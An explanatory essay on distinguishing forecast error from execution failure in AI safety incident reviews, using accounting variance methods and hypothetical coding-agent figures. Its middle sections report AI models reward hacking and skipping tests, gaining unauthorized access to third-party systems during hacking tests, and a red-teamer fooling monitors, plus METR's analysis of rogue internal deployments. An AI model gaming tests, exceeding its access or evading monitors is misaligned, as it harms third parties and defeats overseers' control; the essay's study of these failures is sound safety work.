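# Telling forecast error apart from execution failure in AI safety incident reviews

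## What it means when an AI safety expectation is missed

An AI safety incident review is an inquiry into an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. When the harm exceeds what the developer expected, reviewers have to explain both the harm and the gap. Sometimes the developer misjudged the risk beforehand, which is a forecast error. Sometimes the estimate was sound, but people or machines failed to carry out the precautions it assumed, which is an execution failure. Both can happen at once, and bad luck or a faulty count can cause a gap when neither has happened.

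In a hypothetical case, a lab runs a coding agent, an AI system that does programming work by itself, on 100,000 tasks a quarter. Based on earlier tests, the safety team expects the agent to attempt something harmful, such as deleting files outside its assignment, on one task in 2,500, or 40 times a quarter. A monitor, a second program that checks each action before it takes effect, should stop 39 of every 40 attempts, so the team records an expectation that about one harmful action will take effect that quarter. The log at the end of the quarter lists 40 such actions.

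The forecast may have been wrong: the monitor ran throughout and stopped its usual 39 in 40, but the agent made 1,600 attempts, and 40 got through. Or the forecast was right and somebody had left the monitor off, so that all 40 of the expected attempts succeeded. Or there was one harmful action, just as the team expected, and a fault in the logging software entered it forty times. Bad luck takes a little more setting up. Suppose that all 40 attempts stem from one misleading instruction, which forty copies of the agent read on the same day, and that the monitor either stops the whole batch or misses the whole batch. If it misses one batch in forty, the average is still one harmful action a quarter (40 × 1/40). In thirty-nine quarters out of forty the lab sees none, and this was the other quarter. (Had the monitor's misses been independent of one another, a reviewer could dismiss luck at once.)

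### Terms

A risk forecast is a statement, made before the event, about how likely or how severe a harm will be. It doesn't need to include a number and can be implied, as when a lab releases an agent with no monitor. A safety plan is the set of controls, staffing and procedures a lab intends to have in place, along with the conditions under which they apply. Forecast error is the part of a miss that would have remained, chance aside, if the lab had carried out its safety plan as specified. Execution failure is a departure by the system or the team from the safety plan or from a binding standard, such as a law or a company policy.

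*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as any event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. It also gives a narrower definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which lists the harms that qualify: injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses "hazard" for an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss is narrower than a hazard, because something must have happened that a safeguard or luck kept from doing harm. A postmortem is a written review of an incident, its causes and the remedies.

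In the hypothetical case, every attempt the monitor stops is a near miss, and the near misses are more informative than the incidents. A record of 1,560 stops suggests that the forecast was wrong, while a record of 39 suggests a counting fault. If there were no stops, either the monitor was off or it missed the batch, and only a record of whether it was running can show which.

Several AI terms recur in these reviews. An agent, as Ezell and colleagues use the word, is an AI system that accomplishes tasks by interacting with the world autonomously. Most agents consist of a language model and code that connects it to tools such as a browser. A sandbox is a computing environment isolated from real systems so that mistakes inside it do no damage outside. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and many risk forecasts start from one. A chain of thought is the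 reasoning a model writes out as it works toward an answer or action. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In an example that Ezell and colleagues cite, an OpenAI agent planned in its chain of thought to cheat an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code. A risk report is a developer's own assessment of the dangers from its models and the safeguards against them, so it is a natural place to look for a forecast.

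### Five sources of deviation

Accountants faced this problem long before AI developers did. When a product's actual cost exceeds the standard cost a factory set for it, someone has to explain why. Management accountants have a list of five possible sources for such a deviation, and it applies to AI almost unchanged.

1. Prediction error: an input to the forecast was wrong. The lab expected 100,000 tasks and its staff ran 4 million. The agent and the monitor behaved just as the team had assumed, and forty times the usage gave forty times the harm.
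2. Model error: the inputs were right and the reasoning from inputs to risk was wrong. The team multiplied one agent's rate of attempts by the number of tasks, as if the tasks were separate. But the agents shared a file of notes, and once one of them had written down a trick for getting round a file permission, the others used it too.
3. Implementation error: people or systems departed from the plan. An engineer switches the monitor off to debug it and forgets to switch it back on.
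4. Measurement error: the record of the outcome is wrong. Duplicate log entries inflate the count. The opposite fault is probably more dangerous, because a log that contains only the actions the monitor flagged will omit everything that slipped past the monitor.
5. Random deviation: the forecast, the plan and the count were all sound, and the result fell in the unlucky part of the range that the forecast allowed for.

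Forecast error consists of prediction error, more clearly called input error, and model error. Implementation error is an older name for execution failure. Whether a mistake counts as an input error or a model error depends partly on how the team wrote down its forecast. If the forecast contains the agent's rate of attempts as a plain number, a wrong rate is an input error. If the team derived the rate from an evaluation by assuming that the agent behaves the same in real use as it does under test, and that assumption fails, the same wrong rate is a model error. A reviewer should say which type of error occurred, because fixing an input error requires a better number, while fixing a model error requires a different method.

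This distinction also differs from the one engineers usually make after an incident. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as the web pages an agent reads, and cognitive errors such as misunderstanding a request. Those categories explain why the agent acted as it did, but they don't show whether anyone had foreseen it. For example, an agent might cause harm by following a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in text it reads. The harm is forecast error if the safety plan never allowed for hidden instructions, and execution failure if the plan called for a filter that nobody installed, though the web page and the agent's response are the same in both cases.

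The five-part list broadly derives from work by the accounting scholar Joel Demski and co-authors in the late 1960s and 1970, though the details are less clear. *An extension of standard cost variance analysis* (Dopuch, Birnberg and Demski, 1967) took the accountants' method for checking a factory and applied it to formal decision models, the calculations managers use to arrive at a plan. It observed that standard cost systems could not show when certain deviations were critical to the decision process. *Capacity Costing and Inventory Variance Analysis* (2021) credits Demski's *An accounting system structured on a linear programming model* (1967) with the idea of recalculating the budget after the event, using the information available by then. That idea underlies the modern division into planning and operational variances, for which *Budgetary Control* (Davies and Pain) gives textbook definitions.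 *Optimizing the Search for Cost Deviation Sources* (Demski, 1970) started from the point that a deviation may have several causes, each needing its own kind of search. The five names are best read as a summary of this work, and it is uncertain who first listed them together.

Gee (1986), in *Advanced Management Accounting Problems*, wanted to split forecast variances into three parts: the error that even the best available methods would have left, the part due to conscious decisions to abandon the plan because expectations had changed, and the part due to poor forecasting. He argued that only the last measures the quality of the forecast, but he judged the measurement problems "almost certainly insuperable". Gee had factory budgets in mind, and a factory can't rerun a past month. An AI lab can sometimes run the same model on the same inputs again, which is the main reason to hope for better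 results here. But rerunning the model doesn't help when nobody recorded why a team changed its mind.

The scheme must also classify conscious decisions in Gee's sense, such as a team pausing the monitor for two days because it is blocking an urgent security fix. *The Control Function of Management* (Merchant, 1982) describes control as seeing that plans are carried out or, if conditions warrant, modified. On that view, if someone with the authority to change the plan approved the pause, it is part of a new plan, and the lab should make a new forecast for that plan. If an engineer paused the monitor without that approval, the pause is an execution failure, even if it seemed sensible at the time.

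### Forecast right or wrong, plan followed or not

Leaving aside chance and counting, the forecast was either right or wrong, and the lab either followed the plan or did not, which gives four combinations. The table has an extra row because a wrong forecast can be too high or too low. In every cell, the lab's forecast was about one harmful action.

| | Plan followed (monitor on) | Plan not followed (monitor off) |
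|---|---|---|
| Forecast right: 40 attempts | 1 harmful action | 40 harmful actions |
| Forecast too low: 1,600 attempts | 40 harmful actions | 1,600 harmful actions |
| Forecast too high: 1 attempt | usually none | 1 harmful action |

Two of the four cases end in 40 harmful actions, each because of a different fault. The other two end in one harmful action. In the top-left case, nothing went wrong. In the bottom-right case, the lab's forecast of attempts was 40 times too high and the monitor was off. These two faults cancel, so the quarter's total matches the forecast number of harmful actions and nobody has a reason to open a review. If the monitor is still off when the next version of the agent makes 40 attempts, as the lab had expected of this one, all 40 will go through.

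A rule that starts a review only when results stray far from the plan can't catch that case. Such rules are also cruder in practice than in theory. In *A Study of the Establishment of Cost and Schedule Variance Thresholds*, Hoang and Quick (1993) looked at how American defense programs decide which deviations need an explanation. Tightening the threshold catches more real faults but also means investigating more chance variation. Hoang and Quick collected statistical methods for setting the threshold and interviewed government and contractor staff, none of whom used any of these methods. Managers relied on experience or copied the threshold from the previous contract. The sample was small and its government staff came from one Air Force base, but the finding is plausible. An AI lab should therefore check whether its controls are running even in quarters when results are close to plan.

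### Why the remedies differ

The distinction matters because forecast errors and execution failures call for different responses. For Dopuch and co-authors, the essential difference between controlling a process and controlling a model was how management should respond to a deviation. A wrong forecast calls for new estimates, and perhaps a new plan if those estimates are bad enough. An execution failure calls for repair and enforcement, such as switching the monitor on, finding out why it was off, and adding an alarm.

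Applying the wrong remedy leaves the problem in place. Suppose the agent really makes 1,600 attempts a quarter and the monitor was already on. If the lab responds with a memo about keeping the monitor on, the next quarter brings another forty harmful actions. The opposite mistake is worse. Suppose the monitor was off, but the lab concludes that its forecast was too optimistic and raises it to forty. The next quarter the monitor is still off, forty harmful actions occur, and the forecast matches the outcome. Because the new forecast includes the effect of the execution failure, comparing it with the outcome will no longer reveal that failure.

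When an expectation is missed by chance, adjusting the process in response is a mistake. *Putting quality in project risk management, part 1*, from the Project Management Institute, a professional body, illustrates this with a demonstration by the statistician W. Edwards Deming. Someone drops marbles through a funnel at a target and after each drop shifts the funnel to offset the last miss. If the random errors are independent, each with variance σ², every new miss is the difference between two of them, so the corrections double the variance to 2σ². A lab that tightens its monitor after every noisy quarter and loosens it after every quiet one makes the same mistake. The lab may still decide that a one-in-forty chance of forty harmful actions is more than it can accept, in which case it needs a better plan even though the old forecast was right.

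An "execution failure" is not necessarily an employee's fault. Deming's *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975) assigns causes that lie in the system to management, and only special causes to the individual worker. A reminder may be enough if an engineer forgot the monitor once, but it won't help if every software update silently switches the monitor off.

Reviewers need to find the cause of a missed expectation before they can fix it, and the order in which they check possible causes affects how long the search takes. In the simplest case, where exactly one cause is at work and every check is conclusive, the fastest order on average is to divide each cause's probability by the time needed to check it, then start with the highest result. Suppose a reviewer gives the switched-off monitor a probability of 0.3 and can check it in one hour, gives a counting fault 0.2 and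 four hours, and gives a wrong forecast 0.5 and 200 hours of new evaluations. Checking in that order takes about 104 hours on average, compared with about 202 in the reverse order, which starts with the most likely cause.

The size of the miss is also evidence of its cause. In *Dissaggregation of deviations in cost analysis*, Livnat, Ronen and Swirski (1981) used Bayes' rule to update prior beliefs about the sources of a deviation from its reported size. They found this cheaper but less exact than monitoring every source. In the invented case, the total of forty suggests that the monitor was missing, because the lab expected the monitor to face forty attempts. A missing monitor would produce a total close to forty, while a wrong forecast could have produced almost any number.

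The low-effort search is reliable only if the miss has a single cause. In the case shown in the bottom-right cell of the table, a reviewer who stops at the first fault will switch the monitor back on and close the file, leaving the forecast wrong by a factor of forty.

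## Establishing what was forecast before the incident

A reviewer needs the original forecast to discover that it was wrong by a factor of forty. In the hypothetical case, the safety team had written down its expectation and the assumptions behind it. At a real lab, expectations may be spread across published reports, approvals and chat messages, mostly in words rather than numbers, and some may never have been written down. The reviewer has to turn them into a statement that the outcome could have contradicted, preferably before examining the outcome closely.

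A usable statement of the forecast names the event, the exposure, the period, the likelihood, the severity and the safeguards the forecaster assumed. Exposure, the number of runs, users or hours over which the harm could occur, is easy to leave out. Suppose a lab puts the chance of a destructive error at one in a million, which somebody could honestly describe as "very low" whether it means per task or per quarter. If it means per task, and staff run 4 million tasks a quarter, the lab should expect four such errors every quarter. If it means per quarter, the lab should expect one every 250,000 years.

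A forecast of "data loss" might include the deletion of a test file, or it might mean only the loss of a customer's database. After an incident, each party will prefer the reading that suits it. The reviewer should use documents written before the incident to establish which reading was intended, and record the possible readings if those documents leave it unclear.

### Where to look

Risk reports are the obvious starting point. A long example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the developer of the Claude models published in August. It covers the situation only up to July 15, so a reviewer shouldn't read it as a forecast about any model that came later. Some reports do reach forward. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a claim of very low risk that Anthropic extended to future models within a stated scope. (METR is a nonprofit that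 tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims.)

System cards, which developers publish alongside a model to describe its tests and behavior, give the inputs to a forecast: what the model could do and what bad behavior it had shown. Outside testers publish similar statements. For instance, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and judged it likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But METR also said that the tasks were too easy to set an upper bound on the model's abilities. A reviewer should record both statements so that the postmortem doesn't report "likely unable" as "tested and found unable."

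A safety framework is a developer's policy on which safeguards it must add once a model crosses a threshold. A developer that releases a model without those safeguards is in effect forecasting that the model is below the threshold. To identify that forecast, the reviewer needs the framework's wording at release. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a critical commentary on the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had changed its threshold definitions, narrowing the one for novel biological weapons to models that substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz also expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would find a way to modify or ignore the threshold.

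Threat models list the ways a developer thinks harm could happen, and the gaps are informative too. (A later section covers OpenAI's threat assumptions before the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.) Launch reviews, the internal approvals before a release, are the best place to find conditions of approval, such as "approved for internal use with the monitor on".

Dated internal messages can show what people really expected, which may be gloomier than what the lab published. They are also the easiest source to abuse, because among thousands of messages somebody will have worried about nearly everything, and a reviewer who searches for a warning afterward will probably find one. A sensible rule is to treat the last statement made before the incident by someone with authority over the decision as the lab's forecast, and to list dissenting messages separately, noting who read them.

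The date of a forecast matters because developers revise old ratings. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes how Anthropic retroactively changed its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It did so after discovering that one of its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous material, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic was right to correct the rating, but both versions belong in the file because a reviewer who mistakes the corrected rating for the original will credit Anthropic with foresight it didn't have.

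### Forecasts implied by a design choice

When a team considers a control and leaves it out, it presumably believes that the control wasn't worth having. Sometimes a reviewer can put a number on that belief. Let *p* be the chance of an incident in a quarter without the control, *H* the cost of the incident, *f* the fraction of incidents the control would prevent, and *C* the control's cost. A team that weighs costs against benefits leaves the control out only if

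*p* × *f* × *H* < *C*, and therefore *p* < *C* / (*f* × *H*).

Suppose a monitor costs $50,000 a quarter and prevents 39 of every 40 incidents, and an incident costs $2 million. Leaving the monitor out implies that the team put the chance of an incident below about 2.6% a quarter (50,000 / 1,950,000). This is only an upper limit, and the team may have thought the chance was one in a thousand.

A reviewer can't infer from a missing control alone that the team thought the risk was low. The team may have overlooked the control, lacked the budget for it, or accepted a risk it knew was high. The reviewer needs evidence that the team weighed the choice, such as launch review notes showing that it considered a monitor and rejected it. Without that evidence, the reviewer can conclude only that the plan made no allowance for the risk. Any resulting harm still counts as forecast error, even if nobody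 consciously made a forecast.

A missing control may also reflect trust in a different control. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), developers normally test a model's hacking ability with its cyber safeguards off. They expect the test environment to contain whatever the model does, so the missing safeguards imply a forecast about the environment and don't show that developers think the model is harmless.

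### Conditional forecasts

That belief about containment is a conditional forecast: it holds only if stated conditions are met. An unconditional forecast also covers the cases in which the conditions fail. If *C* now stands for "the conditions hold" and *H* for "harm occurs", the two are related by

P(*H*) = P(*H* | *C*) × P(*C*) + P(*H* | not *C*) × P(not *C*).

Suppose a test has a 0.1% chance of causing outside harm if the sandbox is sealed and a 20% chance if it isn't, and the sandbox is sealed 99% of the time. The overall chance of harm is 0.099% + 0.2%, or about 0.3%. Two thirds of that risk comes from the 1% of tests where the sandbox isn't sealed, which a lab leaves out if it quotes only the 0.1% figure.

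Anthropic's 2026 incidents show what happens when a forecast's condition isn't met. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorized access to third parties' real systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Because of this execution failure, the forecast "with the test environment isolated, a model without safeguards will do no outside harm" was never tested, and it may have been right.

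If somebody had instead approved the tests as "safe" without conditions, the forecast would have been wrong, because it should have included the chance of a misconfiguration. The reviewer has to find out which statement people relied on. People may be tempted to add the condition after the incident, because a forecast of "safe provided that everything works" can never be wrong.

An incident can test one forecast even if it leaves another untested. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It said it had described both faults in earlier system cards. Any forecast that a model would hold back when it found itself on the live internet was tested, and it was wrong in at least these four cases. A reviewer would want to know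 whether the people who set up the tests had used the system cards to judge how much harm a leak would do.

The same post mentions that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own test, again with the cyber safeguards off, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions. Because the access was deliberate, missing isolation doesn't explain why the forecast was wrong. Whoever approved the test expected the model's conduct, or some other control, to keep its actions within bounds, and that expectation was wrong.

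Anthropic's search for such incidents also shows how much the incident rate depends on which runs are counted as exposure. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests that had nothing to do with hacking, and found no further case as serious. Four in 481 million is only one in 120 million, but most of those runs did not test the forecast, so the right denominator is the number of hacking tests that actually had internet access.

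### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Outsiders' forecasts are valuable to a reviewer because the lab can't easily rewrite them. The most thorough one so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and to private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR asked whether the agents working inside these companies could begin a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

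METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The conclusion was split because the evidence was mixed. When progress was easy to check, agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a malicious Claude. Rein fooled the monitors with modest effort, then compiled 16 attack strategies that worked and 16 that didn't. Anthropic's best internal models scored close to chance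 at telling the two groups apart. The agents also routinely cheated on hard tasks, which counts as a motive of sorts. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts. But METR knew of no agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

The table sets METR's forecast beside the invented one.

| | Invented coding agent | METR |
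|---|---|---|
| Event | A harmful action gets past the monitor | Internal agents start a rogue deployment |
| Exposure | 100,000 tasks | Internal agents at four companies |
| Period | One quarter | February 16 to March 16, 2026, then "the coming months" |
| Likelihood | About one expected | Agents "plausibly" could; no figure for whether they would |
| Severity | A single harmful action | Small, and unable to survive a determined shutdown |
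| Safeguards assumed | Monitor on | The companies' security and monitoring at the time |

Critics can fairly object that these conclusions include no probabilities. One reader may take "plausibly" to mean 10% and another 60%, and neither would learn anything from a year without a rogue deployment, because METR described what agents could do, not how often they would do it. The negative conclusion is more useful to a reviewer because METR would have been wrong if it turned out that agents had kept a large deployment hidden from an active investigation in March 2026.

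METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to "increase substantially in the coming months" after March, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. That prediction has a direction but no size or end date. Another assessment can check it if METR measures robustness in a comparable way, but an incident alone can't, because a more robust rogue deployment in the autumn might reflect better agents or worse monitoring. The safeguards were already changing during the exercise. Rein found that altering one setting made an agent's traffic much less likely to be monitored, and Anthropic fixed the flaw within a day.

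Ajeya Cotra, who co-led the METR report, writes in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to bound the risk of losing control of AI with confidence, even over a horizon of months. Cotra adds that companies don't make structured claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. An invented probability could give a false sense of precision. Still, if METR had given a rough probability range instead of writing "plausibly", a later reviewer could have worked out which outcomes ought to surprise METR.

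### Anthropic's August 2026 report and METR's reviews

Anthropic's August report goes further than most toward a checkable structure. Its main argument concerns misalignment, roughly a model's doing things for reasons that its developer would object to. It splits the covered risk into three kinds: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive, and unknown misalignment that is severe but appears only in certain contexts. For each kind *i* it multiplies three factors, so that

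risk = Σ *pᵢ* × *hᵢ* × *uᵢ*,

where *p* is the probability that the misalignment occurs, *h* the catastrophic harm to expect if it does, and *u* the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. A reviewer should like this, because an incident usually bears on one factor more than the others. A monitor that fails to notice an attack is evidence about *u*, for example.

Anthropic states both factors of its forecast in words. It calls unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose "very unlikely" means a probability *p* of 1% to 5%, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means that a share *u* of 30% to 50% of the harm gets through. The product *p* × *u* then ranges from 0.3% to 2.5%, so ordinary readings of the two phrases can give forecasts that differ about eightfold.

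According to Mowshowitz, the claims together pointed to a "very low" risk, which Anthropic raised to "low" to allow for uncertainty. The reviewer should record both ratings, because the difference is Anthropic's own rough estimate of how far off its argument might be. Mowshowitz also notes that the threat model excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, so if an agent wiped a server through carelessness, the incident would not count against the forecast, however bad the damage.

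An event can undermine the reasons for a forecast even if the forecast didn't cover it. Anthropic argues in part that a misaligned model would have to misbehave many times to do serious harm, and that monitoring would catch it at least once. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic didn't notice the unintended internet access in its hacking tests until events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. This is a reasonable objection to the monitoring argument, but an outside partner built those tests, and Anthropic may monitor its daily internal work better.

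Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded to this section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

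Anthropic and METR made the same forecast for the models of July 2026, but their reasoning has different implications for the next model. Risk can stay low as models improve if it is low because training and monitoring work, whereas a forecast based on the models being too weak to do much harm no longer holds once they are capable enough. Anthropic's case also relies on limited capabilities, since its first claim is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, but it has other supports that METR trusts less. A reviewer who records only "low" will lose this difference and be unable to tell whether a later incident should be surprising.

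METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the danger that AI speeds up AI research until people can't keep up with it. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought Anthropic had understated how much AI was accelerating the work, and found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's position in August was that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

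METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with most of the speed-up probably due to AI. This estimate doesn't show that Anthropic's "not yet twice as fast" was a forecast error, because the two figures measure different things. Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI, while METR, three months later, compared the pace of the models' progress with an earlier period. METR's judgment that the August report understated the acceleration deserves weight because METR saw the private evidence, but a reviewer can't infer it from these two figures.

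In an earlier review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) agreed that there was very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and had counted a missing answer as a "no". Evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, persuaded METR. So the February forecast was probably right, but Anthropic hadn't adequately supported it. A review that judges forecasters only by outcomes would miss that weakness.

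### Missing, vague and redacted forecasts

Without a forecast, even an implied one, a reviewer can't measure forecast error. The reviewer can still find an execution failure if the lab departed from a written procedure or a law, and can report the absence of a forecast as a fault in its own right. Reconstructing what a competent team would have expected can be useful, but the reviewer must label the result an ex post standard, a benchmark drawn up after the event, and must not present it as what this team did expect.

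When the forecast is only "very low", the reviewer can choose a generous range of meanings before examining the outcome, then check whether the verdict changes across that range. In the invented case, suppose the team had called harmful actions "very rare" over 100,000 tasks, and the reviewer takes that to mean anything from one to ten. If forty harmful actions occurred independently with the monitor on, they would contradict the forecast at either end of the range. Eight would contradict it only at the low end, so the reviewer would conclude that the forecast was too vague to judge. Verbal forecasts can still be compared with each other when their numerical meaning is unclear. For example, Anthropic's move from "very low" in February to "low" in August for misalignment shows that its assessment of the risk had risen.

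Redaction can hide the reasons behind a published forecast. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about acceleration but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. An outside reader can date the conclusions and hold METR to them but must take some of the reasoning on trust, so an official investigator should ask for the unredacted version.

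Hidden evidence may count against the company. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples missing from the public version of the August report. The trust an outside review deserves depends partly on its terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. Companies had no right to approve the final text of the Frontier Risk Report, but any of them could have silently withdrawn before approving the release of its private information. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. If such a report doesn't criticize a company, a reviewer should therefore not record that METR found nothing to criticize.

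## Dividing a miss into planning and operational variances

Once a reviewer has recovered the original forecast, they can subtract it from the outcome. The coding agent took 39 more harmful actions than the team expected, but that difference doesn't explain why. To explain more of the miss, accountants add a third number, the ex post standard, which is the target they would have set if they had known beforehand what conditions would be like.

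Suppose a company plans to buy 1,000 kg of a raw material at $5 a kilogram. The market price rises to $7, and the company's buyer pays $6.90.

| | Price per kg | Cost of 1,000 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Original standard | $5.00 | $5,000 |
| Ex post standard | $7.00 | $7,000 |
| Actual | $6.90 | $6,900 |

The company spent $1,900 more than it planned, and a manager who sees only that total may blame the buyer. But the plan was $2,000 too low for the market, and the buyer did $100 better than the market. Accountants call the $2,000 an adverse planning variance and the $100 a favorable operational variance. In general,

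actual − original = (ex post − original) + (actual − ex post),

where the first bracket is the planning variance and the second is the operational variance.

The ex post standard cancels out of this sum, so the two parts add up to the total whatever figure the reviewer picks, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal a bad choice. If other buyers were paying $6.50 because they had asked for a discount, the fair standard was $6,500. The planning variance then falls to $1,500, and this buyer overspent by $400.

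aCOWtancy's *Planning and Operational Variances for sales*, a set of study notes for accounting students, gives the usual rule that managers answer for operational variances and not for planning variances. That is fair to the buyer, but somebody set the $5 standard. At an AI lab, forecasting is part of the safety team's job, so a planning variance is somebody's business too.

### The best plan in hindsight

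Demski designed his 1967 version for companies that choose their production plans by linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best mix of outputs when resources are limited. Such a company solves the problem before the period starts, using the prices and capacities it expects, and solves it again afterward with the real ones. It can then compare the original optimum, the hindsight optimum and the actual result.

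Gee uses the example of a fictional perfume maker, Araque. For March, Araque planned to make 5,500 liters of its Fleur perfume and no Jasmin, and to earn £22,000 after variable costs. Then the price of one ingredient fell from £3 to £1 a liter, while processing time and materials turned out scarcer than expected. Araque made 4,250 liters of Fleur and earned £44,200. Under the new conditions, the best plan was 3,040 liters of Fleur and 1,760 of Jasmin, which would have earned £51,680. The forecast was £29,680 below that optimum, and the actual result was £7,480 below it. A manager comparing only the budget with the result would have seen a surplus of £22,200 and not learned that Jasmin had become worth making.

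Araque lost the £7,480 because its plan was out of date. Each liter of Fleur took 1.6 hours in a process with only 6,800 hours available, so Araque could make at most 4,250 liters. It followed the plan as far as it could, so the loss wasn't an execution failure in the sense that matters to an incident review.

A reviewer who wants to separate forecast error from execution failure should therefore keep the safety plan fixed and correct only the assumptions behind it. Demski's standard, which also changes the plan, is better for working out what an accurate forecast would have been worth, and it gives credit for adapting. *A New Framework for Capacity Costing and Inventory Variance Analysis* (Yahya-Zadeh, 2011) warns that companies judging managers against outdated targets will penalize those who change course in time.

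### Market size and market share

In 1977 James Hulbert and Norman Toy applied a similar idea to marketing. They divided a shortfall in sales into a part due to the size of the market, which a marketing manager mostly can't control, and a part due to the company's share of it, which the manager can. Mitchell and Olsen's *Marketing Control* illustrates this with an invented hotel that expected to rent 3,600 rooms at $99 each, or 1% of a market of 360,000 rentals, but rented only 3,000.

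The market had grown to 495,000 rooms, so with a 1% share the hotel would have rented 4,950. It fell 1,950 rooms short of what it could have expected, more than three times the apparent shortfall of 600. The larger market should have brought in an extra $133,650, but the hotel's loss of market share cost it $193,050.

Hulbert and Toy's model was first meant for judging people. *Process improvement through marketing variance analysis* (Weber, Dodd and colleagues, 1997) proposed using it to evaluate the processes of planning and selling instead, by comparing the original plan, a revised plan and the result to see where planning could improve. This use is closer to the purpose of an incident review.

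### The same split for an AI incident

The hotel's rentals are the market multiplied by its share. A simple forecast of AI harm has the same form, with attempts in place of the market:

harm = runs × attempt rate × share missed by safeguards.

Consider a second hypothetical lab, where two things go wrong at once. It expects 100,000 runs, one harmful attempt in every 10,000 runs, and a monitor that misses one attempt in ten:

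100,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 1 harmful action.

What happens is

100,000 × 0.0008 × 0.5 = 40 harmful actions.

The agent made 80 attempts instead of 10. The monitor caught nine in ten whenever it was on, but an engineer had left it off for four ninths of the runs, so half of all attempts got through. (To keep the example simple, luck and counting faults play no part.)

Keeping the plan unchanged and correcting the attempt rate gives an ex post standard of 80 × 0.1 = 8 harmful actions. The planning variance is 7 and the operational variance is 32. These are also the forecast error and the execution failure, respectively, because 8 harmful actions would have occurred if the lab had carried out its plan.

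The number of harmful actions that a bad forecast causes can differ from the forecast error, which here is 7. Suppose that a lab expecting 80 attempts would have added a second monitor, able to stop three quarters of what the first one misses. Only 2 harmful actions would then have got through. By Demski's reckoning, the bad forecast caused 6 harmful actions (8 − 2), because the lab went without a monitor that it would otherwise have added.

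### Which cause to correct first

The figures of 7 and 32 also depend on the order of the calculation. If the reviewer starts with the execution failure, keeping the forecast of 10 attempts but using the monitor's actual record, the middle number becomes 10 × 0.5 = 5. Execution then accounts for 4 harmful actions and the forecast for 35, even though the facts are the same.

| | Monitor misses 10%, as planned | Monitor misses 50%, as happened |
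|---|---|---|
| 10 attempts, as forecast | 1 | 5 |
| 80 attempts, as happened | 8 | 40 |

Compared with the forecast of 1, the higher attempt rate adds 7 by itself and the missing monitor adds 4 by itself. Together they add 39. The other 28 harmful actions needed both causes, because they came from extra attempts that met a monitor that was off. This remainder is the interaction:

(40 − 1) − (8 − 1) − (5 − 1) = 28.

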